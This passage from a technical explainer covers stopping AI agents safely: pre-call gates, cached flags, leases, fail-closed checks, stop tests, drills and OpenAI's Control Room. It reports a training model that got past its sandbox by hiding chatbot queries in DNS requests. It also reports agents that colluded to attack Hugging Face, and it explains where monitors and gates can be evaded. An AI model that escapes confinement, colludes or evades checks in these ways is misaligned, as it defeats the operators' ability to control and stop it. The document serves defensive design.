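Khan accepts that this weakness is unavoidable when developers have to wrap each tool themselves. He offers a program that scans the code for direct calls to known tools, but it misses calls that the software chooses at run time and calls inside third-party libraries. The scan may catch an honest mistake, but it can't show that none remain.

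The operating system can give a stronger guarantee by confining the tools so that the only network address they can reach is the gate's. The forgotten gift-card tool then fails with a connection error the first time it runs, and the developer gets a bug report instead of finding unapproved gift cards in the accounts. Khan repeated his repair tests for all five Python frameworks under such a restriction. The gate still worked, and the operating system refused the unwrapped tool's connection.

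A real deployment also needs a component outside the confined environment to send the payment, because the gate only returns "release" or "refuse" and a confined tool can't reach the payment service even after a release. The confined tests didn't need this component because they had no outside service to reach. A proxy of the kind the NCSC suggests could send the payment, provided it holds the payment credentials and forwards only what the gate has released. A shell script written by the agent would then have neither a route to the payment service nor the credentials to use it.

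Network limits don't cover side effects that stay on the machine. A tool can write to a shared folder, send a message to another local program or change memory that two programs share. This matters if, for example, another program publishes whatever appears in the folder. In Khan's test, all three routes worked for an unwrapped tool until he added a filter on the system calls the process could make, which blocked them all.

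A complete ban on writing files would make a coding agent useless, so Khan also tested a narrower rule that allows writes in one working folder. The builder then has to make sure that no other program acts on files in that folder without its own check. These mechanisms work only on Linux and don't protect against a tool that exploits a flaw in the operating system.

For a refund agent, a small team can put the stop check, the approval record and the payment credentials in one small service instead of building all of this, and give the agent no other way to pay. The harness should still check before each call so it can explain the stop to the user, but a mistake in the harness could no longer move money on its own.

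## What does a check before every call cost, and what if the check fails?

If a small service has to release every refund, each refund waits for that service, and none can go out while it is down. The length of the wait depends on what the service does before it responds. Reading a stop flag (a stored value showing whether someone has stopped the run) can take a thousandth of a second, while a manager may take ten minutes to approve a refund.

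### Reading a flag, applying a rule, asking for a judgement

Reading a flag from the harness's own memory takes almost no time, while reading one from another server requires a request and a reply. There seem to be no published measurements of a bare flag read in an agent loop. Khan's external gate does slightly more, also checking for duplicates and earlier rejections, and it took about 1 millisecond per write in his simulated customer-service conversations.

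The gate can also save each release and cancellation to disk before it answers, so they survive a crash. In this mode, a single machine handled about 12,000 actions a second under concurrent load. Disk speed sets the limit, and by default the gate lets up to 512 decisions share one disk write. Each tool must wait for the write that includes its decision to finish, so the figure measures the gate's capacity, not the delay per call. The refund agent makes one refund every two seconds on average, so one gate could in principle serve 24,000 such agents at once.

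Applying rules takes longer because the check has to read the call's arguments. Yuan and colleagues timed their interception layer over 1,000 consecutive calls on a local installation. They report a median of 8.3 milliseconds, with 95% of checks finishing within 14.7 milliseconds and 99% within 23.1. (A chart in the paper gives slightly different values.) These times include the trip to the gateway and back, so a gateway in another region would be slower. The gateway also limits each agent to 100 requests a minute, and an agent that runs many quick searches could hit that limit long before the 8-millisecond delay became noticeable.

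A refusal can cost much more than the check itself, because the model then has to write another call.

Checks that require judgement add the most delay. If a second model reviews each call, the harness must wait for its reply. Yuan and colleagues put a model reply at 1 to 30 seconds in interactive agents, though a small classifier can be faster. Human review is slower still. In Yuan and colleagues' system, the agent checks for the reviewer's answer every 2 seconds, so even an instant click adds about a second of delay on average.

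The table applies these costs to the 40 refunds. It is an illustration, and the last two times per check are assumptions.

| Check before each refund | Time per check | Added to the 80-second run |
|---|---|---|
| Stop flag, at the speed of Khan's gate | 1 ms | 0.04 s |
| Rules, at the median of Yuan and colleagues | 8.3 ms | 0.33 s |
| A fast model's judgement | 500 ms | 20 s |
| A person's approval | 15 s | 10 min |

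Reading the flag before every refund adds only 0.04 seconds in total, so speed is not a good reason to skip it. The 20 seconds of model judgements are worth reducing. A builder can cut them to 5 seconds, or half a second per step, by having the model judge all four refunds in a batch in parallel. By the time the fourth refund starts, its judgement is 3 seconds old, which is usually fine for a question such as whether the customer is owed the money. The stop flag has to be current, so the harness should still read it immediately before each refund.

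### What caching saves and what it lets through

The number of refunds that start after Stop depends on how old the harness's cached copy of the flag may be. Suppose the operator presses Stop at 21.5 seconds, as before, and the harness refreshed its copy just before that. If the copy may be 5 seconds old, refunds 11 and 12 still start. If it may be 10 seconds old, refunds 11 to 16 start. Doubling the maximum age triples the number of refunds because the whole fourth batch falls within the extra 5 seconds.

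These limits hold only if the harness throws the copy away once it is too old. A common mistake is to keep using the last value when a refresh fails. If the connection to the flag store breaks at 21 seconds, a harness that does this keeps reading "not stopped" and pays all 30 remaining refunds.

Caching would save this agent 0.04 seconds per run but risk six refunds, so it clearly isn't worthwhile here. It starts to make sense when one central service must answer a very large number of requests, or when the flag store is far away and the calls are harmless reads.

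### Polling, pushed updates and leases

A harness can learn of a stop in several ways, and they differ most in what happens when a message gets lost:

| Method | How it works | Delay after a stop | If the connection breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polling | The harness asks for the flag at fixed intervals | Up to one interval | The harness notices the failed request and can stop |
| Pushed update | The control service sends the stop to the harness | Usually a fraction of a second | The harness may not notice, because silence also means "carry on" |
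| Lease | The harness may start calls only until a set time, unless the service renews its permission | Up to the length of the lease | The permission runs out and the harness stops |

Polling is simple, but shorter intervals mean more traffic. A thousand agents that poll every second send a thousand requests a second, nearly all of which return the same answer. Pushed updates avoid this, and they were fast in *Airlock*'s pilot runs. But each harness has to send back a confirmation, and it has to read the flag again whenever it reconnects.

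With a lease, the agent's permission expires unless the service renews it, so the operator can stop the agent by having the service refuse the next renewal, without getting a message through to the agent. A 5-second lease that the harness tries to renew every 2 seconds stays valid after one failed attempt, and after a stop it allows no more refunds than a 5-second cache. The harness should count the 5 seconds from when it sends the renewal request, because if it counts from the reply, a slow reply makes the lease last longer than the service allowed.

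A similar idea is the dead man's switch, in which the agent must send a regular heartbeat and a watcher terminates the agent if one goes missing. Kelly discusses one developer's version in *AI Agent Kill Switches*. Kelly writes for a company that sells stop controls, but the argument for the design is good. An ordinary kill switch runs only in emergencies, so it can break months before it is needed without anyone knowing. A heartbeat runs all the time, so people notice at once when it breaks, because the agent stops for no reason.

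Leases share this advantage and give more control than heartbeats. A heartbeat shows only that the agent is running, so a harness that is paying the wrong customers can still send heartbeats on time. The watcher also needs some way to stop the agent. With a lease, the agent needs continued permission from the operator's side, but a harness that ignores its lease will keep making payments unless the payment service checks the lease too.

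The best arrangement for refunds is probably a pushed stop backed by a short lease. The push normally takes effect within a second, and the lease limits the delay if the push fails.

### OpenAI's Control Room

The largest published example of a cached stop check is a system that OpenAI announced on November 9, 2026. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes it as a central service that tracks every research job that uses a model, including training runs, evaluations and data processing. The service covers only internal research. OpenAI says its public products run on more centralised infrastructure, where it can already withdraw a model quickly, according to Infobae's *OpenAI creó un sistema para frenar a sus modelos de IA* (2026).

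Each job gets an identifier when it starts and sends it with every request to a model. Before the inference engine (the software that runs the model) answers, it checks with Control Room whether that job may continue. Once a researcher or a monitoring system has stopped the job, every engine rejects its requests, whichever model they are for, though the job's own program can keep running.

OpenAI put the check in the inference engine because research teams write their own job code and change it often, while nearly all research uses a few versions of the inference code, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos*. A bug in an experiment therefore can't disable the stop. The check is a gateway before the model, so a job can still run tool calls from a reply it has already received.

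OpenAI's kill switch takes up to 35 seconds from when Control Room receives the instruction to "the moment when further progress is no longer possible", according to OpenAI, quoted in The Indian Express's *OpenAI’s new kill switch can stop ‘rogue’ AI models in 35 seconds*. OpenAI attributes the delay to a cache of authorisations, which it needs to handle the volume of requests, and wants to eliminate the delay.

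If the refund agent ran behind such a system and the operator stopped it at 21.5 seconds, up to 18 more refunds could start. This assumes that the stop comes at the worst moment for the cache, and that the 35 seconds also cover a reply the model has already begun. For a research job that runs for days, 35 seconds is a much smaller share of the work, though an agent attacking another company's servers could still do a lot in that time.

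OpenAI's own experience suggests that the cache wasn't the main problem. In September, a model in training got around the internet restrictions of its sandbox by hiding questions to an outside chatbot in DNS requests, the lookups that turn website names into addresses. Infobae gives the times:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 9:50 | The first reply from the chatbot arrives |
| 10:02 | The monitor raises an alert of the highest priority |
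| 10:05 | A person acknowledges the alert |
| 12:34 | Someone ends the run by hand |

NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* quotes OpenAI as saying that the run "did not stop automatically as expected", which led to confusion about whether it should have stopped. With Control Room, an instruction at 10:05 would have cut off the model before 10:06. But the 35 seconds start only when a person or system gives the instruction, so the same two and a half hours of confusion would have delayed the stop just as much.

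The 35-second figure also comes from OpenAI itself. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that the company has not published independent test results, the number of jobs stopped, or how many of those stops were caused by false alerts.

### When the flag store is unreachable

If a harness can't read the stop flag, it can *fail closed* and refuse the action, or *fail open* and allow it, even though someone may have stopped the run.

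OpenAI chose to fail closed, so if Control Room goes down because of a fault or an attack, the engines reject every request until it is back. Infobae reports that this already applied in November to research on the most advanced models and that OpenAI planned to extend it to the rest within days. The cache presumably lets some requests through during the first seconds of an outage.

Khan also wants the tool to refuse an action if it can't reach his gate, and he tested this from the tool's side. When nobody had started the gate, the action didn't run. When he killed the gate mid-session, the tool refused the next action. After a restart, the gate released new actions but still refused to repeat one it had released before the crash.

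A fail-closed agent is unavailable whenever the flag store is down. If the store works 99.9% of the time, a fail-closed refund agent does nothing for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. A fail-open agent keeps working during an outage, but nobody can stop it. An outage may also be when the operator most wants to stop it, because whatever broke the flag store could have broken the agent as well, and an attacker who controls the agent has a good reason to take the store down.

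Recovery can be quick. Khan's gate rebuilt its records from a log of 1.7 million events in 1.7 to 3.3 seconds, and it accepts no requests until it finishes. If a crash cut off the last entry, the gate skips it, since no tool has yet received an answer based on it. If an earlier entry is damaged, the gate won't start until an operator repairs the log. This could turn a few seconds of downtime into an hour, but running the gate with some cancellations missing from its records would be worse.

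Failing closed everywhere would be too strict, though, because some actions do no harm without a fresh answer and a few do harm when they *don't* happen. Reasonable defaults might look like this:

| Action | Normal check | If the flag is unreachable |
|---|---|---|
| Search the shop's product catalogue | A cached flag, up to 10 seconds old | Continue for a minute, then pause |
| Read a customer's file | A fresh flag and the user's access rights | Refuse |
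| Add a label to a support ticket | A fresh flag and a simple rule | Retry for a few seconds, then pause |
| Pay a refund or send an email | A fresh flag and a rule on the exact arguments, plus approval above a limit | Refuse |
| Release a card reservation or undo half a migration | A fixed clean-up step that the builder wrote in advance | Allow, and record it |

The two reads get different checks because only the customer's file is confidential. Khan's gate, which ignores reads, would protect neither. Clean-up steps, in the last row, are the exception to failing closed because refusing one can do more harm than allowing it. The builder has to decide in advance which steps count as clean-up, because otherwise the agent could use that label to keep acting during an outage.

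A check can also fail while its server is running normally. In one test, Yuan and colleagues buried an attack 50 levels deep in a call's arguments. Their gateway couldn't read that far, so it treated the call as suspicious. In the attacks on Grok-4.3 described earlier, the software instead let a plan run when it couldn't parse the reviewer's verdict. A builder who makes network errors fail closed can easily overlook unreadable answers.

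### The harm of a false stop

Refusing is the safer choice only if stopping does little harm, which is mostly true for the refund agent. If a false alarm stops it after refund 10, 30 customers wait a little longer, and someone can resume the run from the log. A false stop does more damage when an agent is halfway through moving a company's records to a new system or is trying to fix an outage.

Small error rates also add up over a run. If every call in a 40-call run had the 1.2% chance of a false alarm that Yuan and colleagues measured, independently of the others, the run would have a 38% chance of at least one:

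1 − 0.988⁴⁰ ≈ 0.38

Real calls aren't independent, and an agent that only makes refunds might never trigger this kind of false alarm. Still, a doubtful call should rarely end the whole run. If the harness holds just the flagged call, a false alarm delays only one action, whereas cancelling the run would, by this arithmetic, make more than a third of such runs fail for no good reason.

The same reasoning applies to a lost connection. A harness that can't read the flag should retry for a second or two, then save its place and pause rather than cancel immediately. It should also report the lost connection to the model and the operator as the reason for the pause, so that neither mistakes it for a deliberate stop.

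In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026), OpenAI says that an alert of the highest priority pages its safety, security and research teams, who are supposed to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Like a check that fails closed, this rule stops the activity when there is doubt and accepts some false stops as a result. In the September incident, the rule would have required a pause by 10:32, two hours before someone ended the run. A rule like this probably needs a timer that pauses the run automatically, because the people who are supposed to apply it are busy discussing the alert.

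### Asking people less often

A person's approval is the slowest check, and it becomes less reliable with repetition. Someone who has approved 35 ordinary refunds in a row may well click through the 36th without reading it. Approval then delays every refund without screening any of them. Khan describes this loss of vigilance as a known problem in research on human supervision of machines, but leaves it outside the scope of his work. Enforcing rejections helps only if the person was paying attention when deciding. There don't seem to be good measurements of how quickly approval quality falls as agents ask more questions.

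The obvious remedy is to ask a person only about the calls that need one. If three of the 40 refunds exceed $200 and the shop asks only about those, the assumed 15 seconds per approval add 45 seconds to the run instead of 10 minutes. The manager also has time to review each one properly. But if an agent splits a $400 refund into two of $200, neither requires approval. A cap on the total refunded per customer would catch this, and checking it automatically takes milliseconds.

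Another option is to show the manager all 40 refunds in one list, with exact amounts, and have them approve the list once. This suits work that the agent can plan in advance, though the manager may skim a list of 40 too. Sorting the list by amount, or marking the customers who have had a refund before, helps the manager decide which refunds to check first.

People also sometimes don't answer approval requests at all. Khan tested a small program that rejects a held action once its deadline passes, and refuses even a genuine approval that arrives later. This prevents a forgotten refund request from being paid days later, but it also means that a manager who answers five minutes late can't approve the refund. The agent has to submit it as a new action with a new idempotency key. For refunds, a deadline of a few hours seems better than one of a few minutes, since waiting does little harm.

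### What OpenAI's 20% pays for

OpenAI similarly scales its checks to risk when it monitors its own models. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token. If they flag something concerning, automated investigators use more compute to examine the model's actions, its available reasoning and the whole sequence of events. OpenAI estimates the overhead at roughly 20% of the inference compute it monitors, though this varies widely between workloads.

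OpenAI's 20% figure for safety monitoring applies only to the compute it monitors. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* notes that the company hasn't disclosed how much of its compute it monitors, so the total overhead is unknown. OpenAI told The Register that it won't pass the cost on to customers.

For the refund agent, which makes ten requests to the model, a 20% overhead would be like adding two more. Forty flag reads take 0.04 seconds and hardly any computing power. But a flag only carries a decision that someone has already made, so reading it is not a substitute for the monitoring that adds the 20%, which detects when a decision is needed.

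Monitoring can't replace the flag either. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring detects concerning activity. That is useful for training runs that last for days, but the refund agent finishes in 80 seconds, so an alert could arrive more than 28 minutes after the last refund. For short runs with irreversible actions, any judgement meant to prevent harm has to happen before the call, even if that adds 20 seconds. A builder who can't accept the delay for all 40 refunds can require the judgement only for large ones and let a monitor review the rest afterwards.

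## How can a builder show that a stop works?

Seeing a Stop button appear to work is weak evidence that the action stopped. Joshi's harness reported "aborted" while the command was still running. To find such faults, a builder needs a record kept outside the harness, such as a fake payment service's log of every refund it makes, and a test that compares it with the harness's own log.

### Four measurements

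In the table below, the harness *accepts* a stop when it receives the signal and *reports* it when the caller sees that the run has ended. The last column gives the results of Joshi's test, described earlier, in which he pressed Ctrl-C 4 seconds into a 30-second command.

| Measurement | What to count | Target | Joshi's command |
|---|---|---|---|
| New starts | Tool calls and model requests that begin after the harness accepts the stop | 0 | 0 |
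| Late effects | Side effects that pass their commit point after the harness reports the stop | 0 | 1 |
| Time to quiet | Time from accepting the stop until nothing from the run is still working | A limit set for each tool | About 26 s |
| False records | Calls whose logged outcome differs from what actually happened | 0 | 1 |

A builder should report all four numbers, because a harness can improve one while worsening another. If it waits for every slow tool to finish before reporting the stop, it has no late effects but may take minutes to cease all activity. The worst result also matters more than the average, because if a Stop button usually takes half a second but occasionally takes ten minutes, the average describes neither case.

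Refund 10 in the earlier example doesn't count as late if it goes through before the harness reports the stop. The log should still list it, because the operator needs to know that the customer got the money.

Khan set the pass condition for each of his framework tests before running it, so every result was a yes or no. The tests don't need a model, so a team can cheaply run similar ones after each framework update.

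A test should order events by sequence number, not timestamp. If a tool starts in the same millisecond as the stop, the timestamps can't show which came first, and Joshi lists a test that wrongly counted such starts as coming after the stop. In a test, the harness and the fake payment service can take their numbers from one shared counter.

### Stopping a scripted run in every phase

Joshi's card S2, which also sets out the choice between checking once per step and before every call, includes a test procedure. It replaces the model with a script that sends prepared replies and can hold a reply back for as long as the test needs. The test can then stop the run in each phase on purpose. The table applies his six phases to the refund agent:

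| Phase | How the test holds the run there | What to check after the stop |
|---|---|---|
| Before a model request | Pause the harness just before it sends | The scripted model receives nothing |
| While the reply streams in | Send half a reply, then wait | No refund from the partial reply starts |
| While an approval is open | Leave the request unanswered | A later "Allow" has no effect, and the model doesn't hear that someone refused |
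| During a slow hook | Make the hook wait before it allows the call | The hook may finish, but the refund doesn't start |
| While a tool runs | Make the fake payment service answer slowly | The logged result matches the service's record |
| During a retry wait | Have the scripted model report an overload | The harness sends no retry and doesn't switch to a backup model |

After every stop, the test also checks the exit code, confirms that the clean-up hooks ran and looks for surviving processes. For the last check, the test tool should start a child process that starts another, because a harness that kills only the first can leave the second running. It also helps to keep checking until no processes remain. Joshi checked one second after exit and didn't measure how long the surviving processes lasted.

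#### Thirty repeats

Joshi asks for thirty repeats of the open-approval and slow-hook phases. Both are prone to races because a click or the hook's response can arrive at almost the same time as the stop.

Thirty repeats usually catch common races but often miss rare ones. If a fault appears independently in a fraction *p* of runs, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* runs is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Thirty repeats give a 96% chance of catching a fault that appears in 10% of runs, but only a 26% chance for one that appears in 1%. Reaching 95% for the rarer fault takes 299 runs. One of Joshi's own stop tests failed intermittently, once in ten grouped runs, and he never found the cause.

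If the builder already suspects a race between a click and a stop, forcing the order works better than repeating the test. The test can hold both, then release the click first in one run and the stop first in the next, which covers both orders in two runs. The builder can then use repeated runs to look for races that nobody thought of.

A scripted model makes hundreds of runs practical, especially with a fake clock that skips a 60-second retry wait in milliseconds. But Joshi also describes unit tests that passed while the installed application was wrong, in one case because a fake clock hid a real wait. At least one run of each phase should therefore use the installed application and real time.

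#### Checking that the test can fail

A stop test can pass for the wrong reason. For example, if the fake refund finishes in a millisecond, the stop always arrives after it, so the test never covers stopping a call in progress. Joshi suggests planting small mistakes in a copy of the code to see whether a test fails. To test the stop, a builder could delete the check before each tool call, or leave an approval request open after the stop. If every test still passes, the tests are missing a scenario.

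He also placed a marker before each of the 62 exits from the function that runs a turn. His full set of recorded tests reached all 62, but those that replay whole scenarios reached only 16. An exit that no test reaches could leave a process running.

The tests also have to run in every mode that people use. Joshi's engine can run directly or as a service behind a window, but his default test run covered only the direct mode. In service mode, 32 recorded results and six test files had been failing without anyone noticing.

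### Joshi's harness fails its own test

Joshi's paper includes a checklist of 30 items, and his own harness fails the item on stopping because of the interrupted command described earlier. In total, the harness passes 11 items and fails 14, and he did not test the other five.

Joshi built the harness, wrote the checklist and set the scoring rule, and nobody else scored the result. The harness is private and he hasn't published the test scripts, so outsiders can't repeat the assessment. The failures he reports are probably more trustworthy than the passes, since a builder has little reason to invent faults in his own product.

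The assessment also covered only part of the procedure. Joshi stopped three runs during a tool call and one while a reply was streaming in; that last run ended immediately. The mode he used has no approval requests, so these runs couldn't reach the open-approval phase. His regular test suite covers withdrawn approvals, and he reports those tests passed.

### What formal checking of Khan's gate established

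Tests cover only the runs that somebody tried. For a small enough piece of logic, formal methods can cover every possible run, and Khan applied several to the decision logic of his gate:

| Tool | What it does | What Khan applied it to |
|---|---|---|
| TLC | Works through every reachable state of a model of limited size | A model in the specification language TLA+, up to 75 million states |
| TLAPS | Checks a written mathematical proof step by step | A TLA+ model |
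| Verus | Proves that code written in the Rust language meets stated conditions | A model of the decision logic |
| Loom | Runs concurrent Rust code with its threads interleaved in different orders | The gate's actual code |

A manager might approve a refund at almost the same moment as the operator cancels the run. If the gate handles the cancellation first, it must refuse the refund. If it handles the approval first, it may release the refund. The phase test would cover this race only if it were designed to or the timing happened to produce it. A model checker tries both orders, along with every combination of submissions, rejections and repeats within the model's limits.

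Most of this work concerns a model of the gate, though, and the production code is separate. Khan gave both the same 12 million operations, and their answers agreed every time. He describes this as evidence that the code follows the model but not proof, which seems right. At the 12,000 actions a second that Khan measured, a gate would handle 12 million in about 17 minutes, so a difference that needs a very unusual sequence of operations could still appear in use.

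The proof covers only what happens between a tool submitting an action and the gate returning a response. It can't show that every tool submits its actions to the gate, or that a released refund goes through. Khan leaves it to whoever deploys the gate to make sure that an approval came from the operator. Neither his four clauses nor the checked properties guarantee that a held refund ever gets a decision.

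This effort is worthwhile for a gate that guards payments for many agents, because one rare bug would affect all of them. A team with a single refund agent would probably gain more from the phase test, which also exercises the framework and tools.

### Stand-down drills for groups of agents

A harness that passes all these tests may still be hard to stop when it is one of fifty running together. Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* recommends a *stand-down drill*, in which the organisation tells its agents to stop, then checks that they have stopped acting and can no longer access any system. The article advises giving agents no system access until they pass, and running the drill while they work as a team. Tests of single agents can miss coordinated behaviour like that of July 2026, when agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart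 worked together to attack Hugging Face.

The article's definition sensibly asks for more than obedience. An agent that replies "standing down" passes only if its access has gone too. For a group of refund agents, a drill could go like this:

1. Start the agents on a test copy of the shop, with a shared queue of refunds, some helper agents and a scheduled job.
2. Use the kill switch while several refunds are under way.
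3. Try each agent's credentials on the test payment service, from outside the agents.
4. Leave the switch on for longer than the longest retry wait, lease and schedule interval, and count everything that starts.
5. Restart the machines with the switch still on, and count again.
6. Compare the agents' logs with the payment service's record.

The fourth and fifth steps check whether stopped work resumes, which could happen if a scheduler starts a fresh agent or a healthy agent picks up the stopped agent's refunds from the queue. A drill that ends as soon as every screen shows "stopped" would miss both cases.

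The most important result of a stop drill is how long the last agent takes to stop acting. If each of 100 agents independently has a 99% chance of stopping in time, all 100 will stop in time in only about 37% of drills (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). Real failures tend to have shared causes, such as a broken flag store, so the true figure could be much higher or lower.

ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports on a May 2026 workshop held by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Participants warned that an agent with access to several tools and connected services may carry on after responders isolate a single host, so disconnecting one machine may not be enough to pass a test of the stop. They also discussed tabletop exercises, in which staff talk through an incident without touching the systems. Such an exercise wouldn't test the kill switch,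 but it could reveal that nobody knows who may use it. Confusion among the staff delayed OpenAI by two and a half hours in its September incident, so it makes sense to run tabletop exercises as well as test the kill switch.

### What laws and official guidance ask for

Governments have begun to ask for working stop controls, but neither the EU's AI Act nor the main US bill specifies where in the agent loop a harness must check for a stop.

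Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk AI systems. This includes being able to interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state. The safe state matters for calls already running, since cutting off a database migration halfway is unsafe. The article doesn't give a time limit or a test method. It covers uses such as hiring and credit scoring, so an ordinary shop's refund agent probably falls outside it. The EU's Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since July 27, 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates.

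In the United States, U.S. Congress' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is a bill that Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced on July 23. It would make the Department of Homeland Security write rules requiring large AI companies to maintain the ability to do four things:

- stop inference, which means running the model
- end users' access
- suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use that poses a risk
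- shut the system down

The bill covers systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power, and companies that earn at least $500 million a year from them. It would apply to the company behind the refund agent's model, but not to the shop.

Stopping inference, like the gateway in front of the model discussed earlier, still lets refunds 11 and 12 go out. A company could therefore meet this part of the bill even if agents built on its model finish their current batch.

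The bill requires stronger proof. After a serious incident, the department could order a shutdown. The company would have to confirm that it had complied, and the department would have to verify this through an audit, telemetry, an inspection or another forensic review. Violations could cost up to $20 million a day. This process resembles checking a harness's log against an independent record, but at the scale of a company. The bill also counts interference with a lawful shutdown instruction as an incident, even if no damage follows. It exempts structured testing, which should cover a well-run drill.

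A Senate bill announced in September also proposes an "emergency button", according to IT Brew.

The most practical official text is a guide that NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published on October 16, 2026. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains that the guide's title uses "super intelligence" because a recent executive order directs federal agencies to use that term for AI. The guide is voluntary and is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, particularly before release.

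National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* summarises its ten practices. Several concern proof that a stop works:

- Organisations should run drills and build ways to block, contain or terminate agents quickly.
- They should keep time-stamped logs that resist tampering and are detailed enough to reconstruct each tool call, and preserve rejected calls as well.
- After an incident, they should automatically shut down the affected runs and pause similar agents.
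- Before restarting, they should confirm that the shutdown mechanisms work, and check that the improved controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying it.

According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the guide also recommends a shutdown policy for when a monitor fails or someone tampers with it. Builders can test this policy in a drill by switching the monitor off.

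Replay is particularly useful for builders because a team whose agent once paid the wrong customers can turn that run into a script, stop it at the same point and keep the test permanently. The guide's definition of a "control incident" leaves out actions that an attacker induced, for example through prompt injection, but a stop test should include them because a refund to the wrong person must be stopped whoever caused it.

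Neither National Law Review nor The Vanguard USA mentions a required position for the stop check. The guide does call for monitoring the model, harness, host machine and network, so an organisation that follows it would at least have records from outside the harness to compare with the harness's log.
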